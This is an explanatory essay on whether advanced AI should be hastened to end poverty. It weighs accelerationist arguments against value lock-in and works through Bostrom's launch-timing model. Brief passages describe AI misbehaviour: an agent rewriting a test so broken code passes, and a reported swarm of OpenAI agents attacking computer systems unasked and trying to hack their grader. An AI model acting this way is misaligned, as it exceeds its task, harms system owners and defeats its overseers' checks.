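# Should advanced AI be hastened to end poverty? The case for speed and the objection that haste makes bad values permanent

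## The question and the terms in which it is argued

People disagree about whether companies and governments should speed up or slow down the development of more capable artificial intelligence. Accelerationists want to speed it up because they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks of speed. They argue that advanced AI could end poverty and cure most diseases, so every year of delay means more preventable deaths. Many of their critics fear that a very capable AI would escape human control and kill people on a vast scale. Other critics worry about AI that does exactly what its owners want. They argue that companies that deploy AI early would build today's values and profit motives into institutions that later generations could not change, and they point to nuclear weapons as a technology that nobody managed to take back.

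"Advanced AI" usually means either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. A single AGI system could, for example, replace an accountant, a translator and a research chemist. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Such a system might find in a week a drug that would take the best laboratories thirty years, and outdo the best lawyers by a similar margin. The border between the two is vague. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does not define either term precisely in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* because, he says, his reasoning does not depend on where the line falls.

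### The two arguments

The argument for speed goes from AI's benefits to a duty to hasten it:

1. Poverty and disease kill or blight the lives of very many people every year.
2. Advanced AI could end most of this harm, and its benefits would reach the people who suffer it.
3. The sooner people have such AI and use it, the more of these lives it saves or improves.
4. Building it sooner would not cause harms as great as those it prevents.
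5. People who can prevent great harm without causing harm as great ought to do so.
6. Therefore people ought to build advanced AI sooner.

The argument for waiting goes from the permanence of early choices to a duty to hold back:

1. Those who first deploy advanced AI choose the values and incentives that govern its use, whether or not they mean to.
2. Companies and governments that deployed it now would choose partly mistaken values, and profit would weigh heavily in the choice.
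3. Once institutions depended on such AI, later generations could not change these values.
4. With more time, people would choose better ones.
5. A grave mistake that nobody can correct is worse than a benefit that arrives late.
6. Therefore companies and governments ought to wait before they deploy advanced AI.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, came close to the argument for speed when he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He did not estimate how many lives, and he skipped the comparison of harms in premise 4. The manifesto mentions "existential risk", the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, only as one of the names of a campaign against technology.

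A 2024 column in Prospect contains an early form of the argument for waiting, but a mild one, since it warns of lasting rather than permanent influence. The columnist warned that whoever's worldview ChatGPT carries could have this influence, and noted that American and British sources are heavily represented in the texts such models learn from.

The argument for waiting does not depend on alignment failing. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. If a company tells an AI agent to repair a faulty program, an aligned agent repairs it, while a misaligned one rewrites the test so that the faulty program passes. Solving alignment completely would remove one large reason for caution, but a perfectly obedient AI would still serve whatever goals its owners had at the time.

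Most of the premises in both lists are factual claims or forecasts. Economists can study whether new technology reaches the poor, and historians can study what became of attempts to undo nuclear weapons. It is harder to judge in advance whether anyone could withdraw AI after deployment, or what people would do with the time gained by a delay, but these are also questions about what would happen. The moral disagreement is mainly about how to weigh delayed benefits against lasting mistakes.

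### What "faster" and "slower" can mean

The first argument is for a duty to build advanced AI, and the second is for a duty not to deploy it yet. A person could accept both because "faster AI" can mean at least three different things.

- **Faster research at the frontier.** The frontier is the most capable AI systems existing or in training at a given time. Research there speeds up when companies train more capable models sooner.
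- **Earlier deployment.** Deployment is putting a system to use in the world. It comes earlier when a company releases a finished model in March instead of testing it until September.
- **Wider diffusion.** Diffusion is the spread of a technology to the people, firms and countries that could use it. It speeds up when a rural clinic gets diagnostic software that hospitals in the capital already have.

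Some people in the debate distinguish between developing AI and deploying it. In Bostrom's 2026 model, the best course is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Elon Musk, whose company builds AI models, made a similar distinction in September 2026. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but said that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Development and deployment can't be fully separated, because companies pay for the next model partly by selling the present one.

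Which kind of speed would save lives depends on what people are dying of. A child with a curable infection needs diffusion, first of medicine and perhaps also of AI that helps a nurse recognise the illness. A patient with Alzheimer's disease needs a discovery, which faster research might bring. The argument for waiting also applies more strongly to some of the three kinds of speed than to others. A model that never leaves the laboratory does not affect courts, schools or welfare offices. Diffusion is how a technology becomes hard to remove, even though it looks like the gentlest kind of speed.

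"Slower" is ambiguous too. It can mean a permanent ban or a delay that ends on a set date or once developers have met some condition, such as a safety test. If AI would cure a disease that kills a million people a year, a five-year delay would mean about five million more deaths, whereas a ban would mean a million more every year until somebody found the cure by other means. In Bostrom's model, a very high risk of annihilation is acceptable when the only alternative is never to build superintelligence, but for many levels of risk it is better to wait a few years if postponement is possible.

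Some proposals are hard to classify as either a delay or a ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, propose a treaty of unlimited duration against building it, but Bostrom reads them as wanting to build it eventually, after a very long wait. A delay that lasts until developers meet some condition can also become a ban, without anyone deciding on one, if nobody can ever show that they have met it. The argument for waiting supports only a delay, and only one in which people come to choose better values, while the argument for speed is strongest against a ban.

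### Entrenchment and lock-in

Premise 3 of the argument for waiting is that later generations "could not change" the values in place. Critics of early deployment sometimes mean only that these values would become entrenched, meaning difficult but still possible to change. For example, a hospital that has kept its records in one firm's software for twenty years can move to another firm's, but it must retrain its staff and may lose files.

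Lock-in happens when a state of affairs becomes so stable that it will very probably last for an extremely long time. For example, a ruler could put AI systems in charge of every army and police force on Earth, order them to keep his dynasty in power, and leave nobody able to switch them off. Value lock-in is the lock-in of the values by which the world is run. If a world government in 1700 had had such systems and ordered them to defend slavery, slavery might never have ended.

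The argument for waiting depends on lock-in, where values become permanent, or something close to it. If early deployment only entrenches present values, later generations can still change them, and a fair comparison would weigh the burden of doing so against the lives lost to delay. That burden could be great enough to justify waiting, but someone would have to show that it is. History also offers many entrenched arrangements to study, but nobody can yet confirm a case of lock-in because that would require knowing that it lasted.

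### Whose interests count

How to weigh delayed benefits against lasting mistakes depends on which people count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist or will exist regardless of present choices. An impersonal view also counts the interests of people whose existence depends on those choices.

Suppose that postponing a cure by ten years would lower the chance of human extinction. On a person-affecting view, we should count the patients who would die during the delay and the living people whom extinction would kill, but not the generations who would never be born. On an impersonal view, we should count all of them, and those future generations could be so numerous that they outweigh everyone alive today.

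The person-affecting view leaves out more people than it first appears to. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) points out that almost any action with large effects on the future also changes who is born, since different sperm fertilise different eggs. Almost everyone in the distant future would therefore not exist if people now chose differently, so in practice the view covers only people alive today and a few others, such as children already conceived.

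The argument for waiting is meant to protect later generations. Someone with a strict person-affecting view could therefore grant that early AI would lock in bad values for ten thousand years and still give no weight to most of the people who would live under them. But if AI also lengthened lives by centuries, as some accelerationists hope, people alive now would spend most of their own lives under those values.

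### How the dispute arose

Bostrom set out much of the moral framework for this debate in 2003, in a paper about technology in general and space settlement. He calculated what humanity forgoes when advanced technology is delayed. He concluded that utilitarians who count all future people should still put safety ahead of speed, while those with a person-affecting view have more reason to hurry.

A movement for speed formed on Twitter almost twenty years later. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a user under the pseudonym Beff Jezos introduced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good through evidence and reasoning. Many of its members worry about AI. "Accelerationism" already referred to the idea, linked above all with the British philosopher Nick Land, that intensifying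 capitalism would transform society. In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer.

In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon described how the group began. He and a few others met in Twitter's live audio rooms to talk about the meaning of life, and bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety, which they saw as part of a wider effort to control people's lives.

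Poverty played little part in the founders' reasoning. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from a claim about physics, that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). They treat life, intelligence and capitalism as products of this tendency. They infer that markets should adapt to new technology without control from above. They also infer that people should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, and they profess no particular allegiance to biological life.

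*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* does not mention the poor. One reader objected in a comment that a doctor who refused to treat a cancer patient because the universe willed her death would persuade nobody. The objection is a good one, because a tendency in physics is not desirable just because it exists.

The humanitarian claim became prominent with Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023. Andreessen listed the accounts of Jezos and bayeslord first among his "patron saints" and used Land's phrase "techno-capital machine", but he also presented poverty as a problem that invention solves, as heating solved cold and vaccines solved pandemics. A reader can accept that argument and still reject everything the founders wrote about entropy. A month later the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The columnist in Prospect saw the affair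 as a contest between accelerationists and "doomers", the accelerationists' name for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity.

By 2026 that division no longer described the heads of the companies well. In January, according to Semafor, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, still wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies, though carefully. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, without halting training. Altman and Musk backed him, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. The labels have also become harder to apply. Häggström, in his post *full speed ahead*, calls a recent paper by Bostrom and another by Amodei accelerationist, although Bostrom's paper often recommends a pause before deployment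 and Amodei has now asked for a slower pace.

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. He wrote that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded them. Outsiders have reason to treat his account of the acceleration with some care, because he sells the technology and relies on what AI companies report about themselves.

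His reasons concern safety far more than values, although he adds that more time would let the public deliberate about how to use AI. He still shares the hopes behind the argument for speed, and writes in the same essay that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has in mind a delay of perhaps a year or two. If his forecasts are even roughly right, some patients alive today would die during that delay of diseases that AI would soon have cured, and companies and governments have to decide now whether the extra time is worth those deaths.

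## The case for speed: how AI could end poverty, and what delay would cost

The humanitarian case for speed starts from the bleak prospects that the poorest people probably face without advanced AI. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) projects that 811 million people, about one in ten, live in extreme poverty in 2026, meaning on less than $3.00 a day. The Bank measures this in 2021 prices and adjusts for the cost of living, so a person on the line can buy roughly what $3.00 would have bought in the United States that year. For 2024, the latest year with enough household surveys, the World Bank (2026) gave a figure of 824 million in its September update.

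The share of people in extreme poverty fell from 43% in 1990 to about 10%, largely because incomes rose in East Asia and then in South Asia, but it has barely changed since 2019. Over the past decade, the incomes of the world's poorest tenth grew by only 0.1% a year, compared with 2% for people with middle incomes, according to Minfin's *Світовий банк пояснив, чому рівень крайньої бідності $3 досі необхідний* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an article by World Bank economists. Aid has also fallen by about 30% in two years. Daniel Gerszon Mahler, an economist at the Bank, cites projections that 600 million more people could fall into extreme poverty by 2050 if countries stay on their current paths.

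Delaying AI could also mean more deaths from disease. The journalist Kelsey Piper noted in 2023 that about 150,000 people die every day and that five million families a year bury a child under five. She considered nearly all deaths in some sense preventable with sufficiently advanced medicine. By her figures, such medicine could prevent up to 55 million deaths a year. A year's delay to AI would lead to fewer deaths than that, since AI would not find every cure and no cure reaches everyone. If its discoveries prevented one death in ten, a year's delay would mean about 5.5 million more deaths.

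### From machine experts to cheap goods

Accelerationists expect AI to help by making expertise plentiful. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a doctor or a plant breeder, and many of those who qualify leave for richer places. Anyone with enough computers can copy a trained AI model in far less time. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagined a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Some copies could design vaccines while others planned power grids or advised village nurses.

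So many experts would speed up research. Piper compared the tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers at work today with the hundreds of millions of better ones that AI could supply. She argued that someone who expects human scientists to cure cancer in 2200 should think there is a good chance of a cure within years once AI can do those scientists' work.

Amodei, who used to work in biology, gives a more detailed reason. He guesses that more than half of the progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique based on a defence system in bacteria. Biologists had known of that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that hundreds of such discoveries are waiting for researchers who are better at connecting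 what people already know. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as fast, so that five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of medical progress. CRISPR is weaker evidence that so many discoveries are waiting than it looks, because in hindsight we notice the connections that worked and forget the equally promising ones that failed.

Better methods and more machine labour would raise output, but people become richer on average only if output grows faster than population. In a country where the economy grows by 4% a year and the population by 2.5%, output per person rises by about 1.5%. If the economy grew by 20% a year instead, the same population growth would still leave output per person rising by about 17%.

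Finally, goods would become cheaper. Sam Altman argued in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that labour makes up much of the cost of most things, so AI and robots that did the work would lower the price of housing, education and medicine. He did not expect markets to spread the wealth without help, so he proposed taxing large companies and land and giving the proceeds to every adult citizen. But his scheme was for the United States, where very few of the world's poorest people live. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024) he also argued for building quickly, warning that AI would be scarce and mostly a tool for the rich unless companies built enough chips and power plants.

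Andreessen relies entirely on markets to bring AI's benefits to the poor. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that the owners of a technology earn most by selling it to as many customers as possible, so they keep lowering the price until nearly everyone can afford it. His later manifesto also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates. But Nordhaus studied American businesses, and his estimate does not show how the other 98% is divided between rich and poor. Firms also have little reason to develop products for people who live on $2 a day unless someone else pays.

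### Why growth might accelerate

All of this could happen with economic growth at familiar rates. The claim that growth itself would become many times faster comes from growth theory. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson noted that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. He asked whether AI could raise the growth of world output above 30% a year, which he called explosive growth, and concluded that sufficiently advanced AI plausibly could.

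His argument depends on a feedback loop. For most of history, a new idea such as a better plough let the land feed more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth therefore sped up over thousands of years. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. AI could restore it, because people can turn extra output into more computers and robots, which produce more goods and more ideas.

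A simple model shows why growth would keep rising if machines did all the work, including research. Suppose there are *M* machines, each of which costs one unit of output to build and produces *A* units a year, so total output is *A* × *M*. If society reinvests a share *s* of this output in new machines, it builds *s* × *A* × *M* of them a year, and the stock of machines grows at the rate *s* × *A*. If each machine produces half its own cost in a year and society reinvests 20%, growth is 10% a year, ignoring wear. If research then doubles what each machine can produce, growth doubles to 20%, and it keeps rising as long as research keeps improving the machines.

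Growth is much harder to sustain if some of the work still needs people. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) uses a standard formula for an economy in which machines do a share *f* of the tasks and people do the rest:

Y = (K / f)^f × (L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital (the machines), *L* is labour and *f* is the share of tasks that machines do. If the number of machines doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^f, which is about 1.23 when machines do 30% of the tasks, 1.87 when they do 90%, and 2 when they do everything. As long as people do some of the tasks, doubling the machines less than doubles output, and growth from reinvestment alone fades. Under full automation, that growth does not fade. The essay takes a growth rate of 18% a year for a fully automated economy from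 the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and assumes that the leading economies will complete the transition in about 15 years.

### The bottleneck objection

Critics reply that some essential step will stay slow however fast the others become. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with nine spent on work that AI could do instantly and one on a trial that nobody can shorten. AI would then make development ten times as fast, and greater intelligence would not speed it up further. If the trial took five of the ten years, AI would only double the speed.

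Amodei accepts that several things limit what intelligence can do, including how fast cells and animals grow, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, and people's laws and habits. He counts nuclear power among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. Because of these limits, he forecasts a tenfold acceleration of biology and doubts that a hundredfold one is possible.

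He also thinks AI would gradually find ways around many of the limits. For example, it could build better cell models so that researchers needed fewer animal experiments. Drugs that work very well also need less testing than drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Even a bottleneck that nobody can remove may matter little for a single discovery. If AI found a cure for cancer in 2035 and trials and manufacturing took another five years, patients would have it in 2040 instead of perhaps 2200.

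The objection is stronger against explosive growth, because a trial delays a drug only once, while a task that only people can do limits output every year. The formula above may even understate the problem, since it assumes that abundant machine output can partly make up for a shortage of human work. A clinic with no nurses can't give injections, however many vaccines machines design.

Most forecasts are also far below 18%. According to Coefficient Giving, mainstream economists mostly expect AI to add tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. It also cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which AI experts predicted growth of about 5% a year in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. In an International Monetary Fund scenario with high AI adoption, sub-Saharan Africa's output gains about 4% in total over ten years.

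Coefficient Giving replies that these forecasters did not assume full automation. It adds that 18% may be too low, since some prominent economists have found that growth could rise without limit once machines build better machines and do the research. The different assumption explains why the forecasts differ, but it doesn't show that full automation will happen. The essay assumes robots that can do almost all physical work, from cooking to construction, and concedes that the takeoff would fade if AI automated only mental work. It also says that over the past five years believers in AI have predicted its capabilities better than sceptics have. That is a reason to trust their forecasts of AI's capabilities, but economists could accept those forecasts and still expect slow growth.

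### What growth and delay mean for a household

The average person in extreme poverty consumes $1.95 a day in 2026, compared with $1.80 in 1990, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. This comparison understates progress because people who rise above $3 a day drop out of the average, but it shows how far below that line the remaining poor are.

A household living on $2 per person a day needs its consumption to grow by half to reach $3. At an annual growth rate *g*, this takes ln(1.5) / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 20 years at 2%, about 10 at 4%, and a little over 2 at 20%. At 0.1%, the rate at which the incomes of the poorest tenth grew over the past decade, it would take about 400 years.

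The 20% figure comes from Amodei, who describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow at this rate each year. Half of the growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of technologies that AI has improved. Several East Asian economies grew at about half that rate, around 10% a year, in the late twentieth century. Amodei says his scenario won't happen by default, and that he is less confident about growth than about inventions.

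He writes that 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years, which is slightly optimistic. He puts the region's output at about $2,000 per person, and China's is about $13,000, so it would take just over ten years with a constant population and about twelve if the population grew by 2.5% a year.

The same method can estimate how much longer a delay would keep people poor. If a slowdown postpones 20% growth by a year, and the household's consumption grows by 4% during that year instead, the household crosses the $3 line about nine months later. If its consumption does not grow at all that year, it crosses a full year later. For 811 million people, a one-year delay could therefore mean up to 811 million additional person-years of extreme poverty. This is an upper limit because it assumes that fast growth would reach every poor household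 as soon as it began.

In September 2026, as calls to slow AI multiplied, the Czech daily Hospodářské noviny argued that slowing down does enormous harm, much of it to the poorest. Its example was an after-school programme in the Nigerian state of Edo, where, it wrote, pupils with an AI tutor learned as much in six weeks as others do in a year and a half or more. The newspaper also opposed a race without rules, and called for governments and companies to spend enough on safety to let AI advance as fast as possible.

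The World Bank tested that programme in 2024, with teachers present and AI much weaker than today's. The test is good evidence for spreading AI that already exists, but pupils could keep using such a tutor even if every company stopped training more capable models. The newspaper's argument applies better to patients with diseases that nobody can yet cure. Slower research could still hurt pupils if it delayed cheaper models that run on an ordinary phone.

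### From "could" to "should hasten"

*Machines of Loving Grace* is not, for the most part, an argument for building AI sooner. Its forecasts begin at the moment when powerful AI exists and cover the five to ten years after that. Amodei does urge democracies to develop AI quickly, but his reason is that they should stay ahead of autocracies. A person who accepts all his hopes for the poor needs three more premises to conclude that people should hasten AI:

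- The gains reach the poor.
- They arrive earlier by about as much as the development of AI speeds up.
- Speed does not lower the chance of a good outcome by enough to cancel the benefit.

Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. According to Coefficient Giving's essay, accelerating AI would be the right policy if we could be confident that poor countries would catch up quickly by default, but they will probably lag. The poor can still gain without the gap narrowing, as e15's Czech article *Nerovnost není chudoba. Proč AI rozvojovému světu pomůže, i když bohatí utečou* (2026; the title begins "Inequality is not poverty") points out. If incomes in Nairobi double while those in New York triple, people in Nairobi are still much better off.

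The world already produces enough to end extreme poverty, which is a more troubling fact for accelerationists. The average extremely poor person is $1.05 a day short of the poverty line. Closing that gap for 811 million people would take about $310 billion a year if every dollar went to the right person, which is less than 1% of world output. It is fair to ask why people who don't share enough now would share the output of AI. Accelerationists can answer that past falls in poverty came mainly from growth, and that giving becomes easier as people grow richer. That is reasonable, but it requires either growth in the places where poor people live or richer people who choose to give.

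The premise about timing can also be false. Gaurav Nayyar, who directs the World Bank's annual report on development, called AI a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity" in the Bank's August 2026 release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth*. According to the same release, nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. If a school will get electricity in 2035, an AI tutor ready in 2028 helps it no sooner than one ready in 2030, unless AI also speeds up power line construction.

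But a pause could also last longer than intended. The forum user wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that recent progress depends on a surge of investment, which a pause would end and which would be difficult to restart. This is a prediction about how investors would behave, and it is more convincing about a complete halt than about a slower pace.

The third premise divides people who share the same hopes. As a rough calculation, suppose that a good outcome would give people alive today 40 years of benefits, and that its chance is 90%. Bringing it forward by a year adds 0.9 expected years of benefit, while each percentage point taken off the chance removes 0.4. Gaining that year is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a good outcome by less than 2.25 percentage points. Counting the lives that a catastrophe would cut short would lower this threshold,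 and so would counting later generations, who would also lose the benefits.

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, has argued that these later generations should not settle the matter. He regards the long-term effects of both AI safety research and acceleration as highly speculative, so he prefers to compare their near-term effects. On that comparison he saw no clear advantage for safety research, because faster AI could lengthen and enrich the lives of people alive now. He also argued that if AI replaced humanity, the AI systems might themselves have valuable lives. His critics replied that if haste made an AI takeover more likely, that would be a permanent effect of haste, and a much larger one than bringing the benefits forward by a few years.

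Piper wrote that faster AI might be her grandparents' best chance of living more than a few more years, but she still wanted AI development to go much slower because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. Amodei has moved toward her view. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared those institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. By September, when he asked companies to slow down, he had come to think that the benefits were worth waiting for if the wait made a good outcome more likely.

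## Bostrom's model of the best time to launch superintelligence

In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom tries to calculate how long people can delay superintelligence before the delay does more harm than good. He considers only people alive now and judges each launch date by how long and how well they can expect to live. He treats the launch as a single event, although he grants that the real process may be gradual.

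Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, while some critics of AI compare it to Russian roulette. Someone who decides not to play roulette stays healthy, but the patient still has a failing heart if she refuses the operation. Similarly, without superintelligence people will go on dying, at present about 170,000 a day. The patient may have good reason to postpone the operation if a better surgeon is on the way, but she could die while she waits.

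### The simplest version

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a superintelligence that worked as intended would develop medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. A person who faced that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average.

Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it now, instead of never, raises life expectancy if

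(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The limit is so high because the medicine would add so many years of life. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, so that they had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. He has since told critics that he does not call a 97% risk acceptable. The figure is the point above which a launch would shorten the average life, and the calculation leaves out many other things that matter.

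### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after researchers have made the technology safer. The timing model needs five quantities:

- *m₀* is the yearly risk of death before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- *m₁* is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, 1/1400 or about 0.07%.
- *p₀* is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *g* is the share of the remaining launch risk that safety research removes each year.
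- *r* is the same rate of progress in continuous form, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). If *g* is 10%, *r* is about 0.105.

After a wait of *t* years, the risk at launch has fallen to *p₀*e^(−*rt*). A person's expected remaining years are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

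At the best launch date, waiting a little longer would neither raise nor lower this total, so its derivative is zero. Differentiating and cancelling the common factors gives

p₀e^(−rt) × (m₀ + r) = m₀ − m₁

and solving for *t* gives the best wait:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best course is to launch at once.

Suppose that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Then *m₀* + *r* is about 0.130 and *m₀* − *m₁* is about 0.0243, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.186. People should therefore launch at once if the initial risk is below about 19%. If it is 20%, they should wait about eight months, and if it is 50%, a little over nine years. The formula gives these results for other rates of progress:

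| Risk removed each year | Launch at once if the risk is below | Wait if it is 20% | Wait if it is 50% | Wait if it is 80% | Wait if it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

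Bostrom prints 14.3 years instead of 31.4 for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. This looks like a mistake, because 14.3 is also his entry for an 80% risk.

In Bostrom's model, the best wait is short when safety research progresses either very fast or very slowly. When progress is very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work. When it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, so launching is often optimal despite a high risk.

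In Bostrom's model, the initial risk that superintelligence kills everyone affects when people should launch it, but not how much risk they should accept at launch. With 10% progress, they should launch once the risk has fallen to 19%, whether it started at 50% or 95%.

### Impatience and caution

The model so far counts a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as a year of life now. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, Bostrom's formula values 1,400 expected years at about 33 present years and 40 expected years at about 18. Successful superintelligence then makes life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable. If the alternative is never to launch, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to about 44%.

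Discounting also makes the best wait longer, especially when the risk falls slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model without discounting is to launch immediately. With discounting at 3%, the best wait is 29 years, and about half the people now alive would die before the launch.

Discounting can also favour speed, because impatient people want a better life soon. Bostrom considers a case where life after the launch is twice as good as life now. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, 6.7 years at 3% and 5.7 years at 5%.

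Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. To account for this caution, he makes each extra year of life worth a little less than the one before. In his main version, the value of a life of *x* years is proportional to *x*^0.74. For the case above with a 3% discount rate, this lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4.

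That is fairly mild caution. A person with 40 years left and this attitude would refuse to flip a coin between immediate death and 80 more years, but would accept if the prize were slightly more than 102 years. Without discounting, she would also prefer launching superintelligence to never launching it at any risk up to about 93%. Bostrom based the exponent on health economists' estimates of how people value longer lives. Applying the same curve to a life of 1,400 years is a guess, because nobody has lived that long.

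Caution matters even more when AI's main benefit is higher income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. If, for example, income grows by 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year, after five years people would be 1.6 times as rich and the total risk would be about 5%. After 40 years they would be 45 times as rich, with a total risk of 33%. Someone who valued every doubling of income equally might accept the longer run, but someone who cared little about further doublings once she was comfortable would stop early. Jones found that the best length of time depends heavily on how much people value further increases in income, and that people should accept much more risk if AI also lowers mortality. By this reasoning, the poor have more reason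 than the rich to accept the risk, since a household on $2 a day gains far more from its first few doublings than a wealthy household does from its next few.

### A short pause once AGI exists

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, so Bostrom also divides the wait into the time developers take to build AGI and a deliberate pause between having it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up at the start of the pause because researchers could test the system itself and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow once they had solved the easier problems.

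In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI arrives in five years and safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, the research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year and 5% a year for the next five. An initial risk of 50% falls to 39% by the time AGI arrives, to 27% after the first four months, and to 20% after one more year. The best course is to launch then, after a pause of about 16 months. Waiting another year would lower the risk by only one percentage point, while about 2.5% of the people now alive would die.

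In this model, building AGI faster can also be the better choice. In the same scenario, with an initial risk of 20%, developers who can't speed up the arrival of AGI should pause for about nine months after it arrives and launch with a risk of about 9.4%. If they could have AGI immediately, they should do so and pause for 16 months before launching. The risk at launch would be slightly higher, at about 10.4%, but the launch would come four and a half years sooner. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", although he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

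The strategy assumes a burst of safety progress after AGI arrives. Without that burst, developers would have no special reason to hurry towards AGI. The strategy also requires them to pause just when they have the most valuable product in history and competitors close behind. The paper lists many ways a pause could go wrong.

Bostrom also considers safety tests whose results are unknown in advance. Developers should then choose a rule instead of a date, launching soon if the tests go well and later if they go badly. In the five-year scenario, when developers begin without knowing how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, testing makes the launch earlier. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay when the system fails the tests.

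How long it is best to wait also depends on medical progress. If researchers found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, it could make sense to wait much longer, and in one of Bostrom's examples the wait might be 50 years. One reader objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he builds elaborate models of safety progress. The objection is fair, because most of his results assume that people will keep dying at today's rate until the launch. But weaker AI could make the wait more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, which would favour an earlier launch.

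### Why the poor, old and sick might want an earlier launch

The figure of 40 remaining years is an average, and people with less time left have more reason to hurry. If a launch today carries a 50% risk and safety research removes 10% of it each year, Bostrom's formula implies that an 80-year-old with ten years left should want a launch in about four months, while a 20-year-old with sixty years left should want to wait almost thirteen years.

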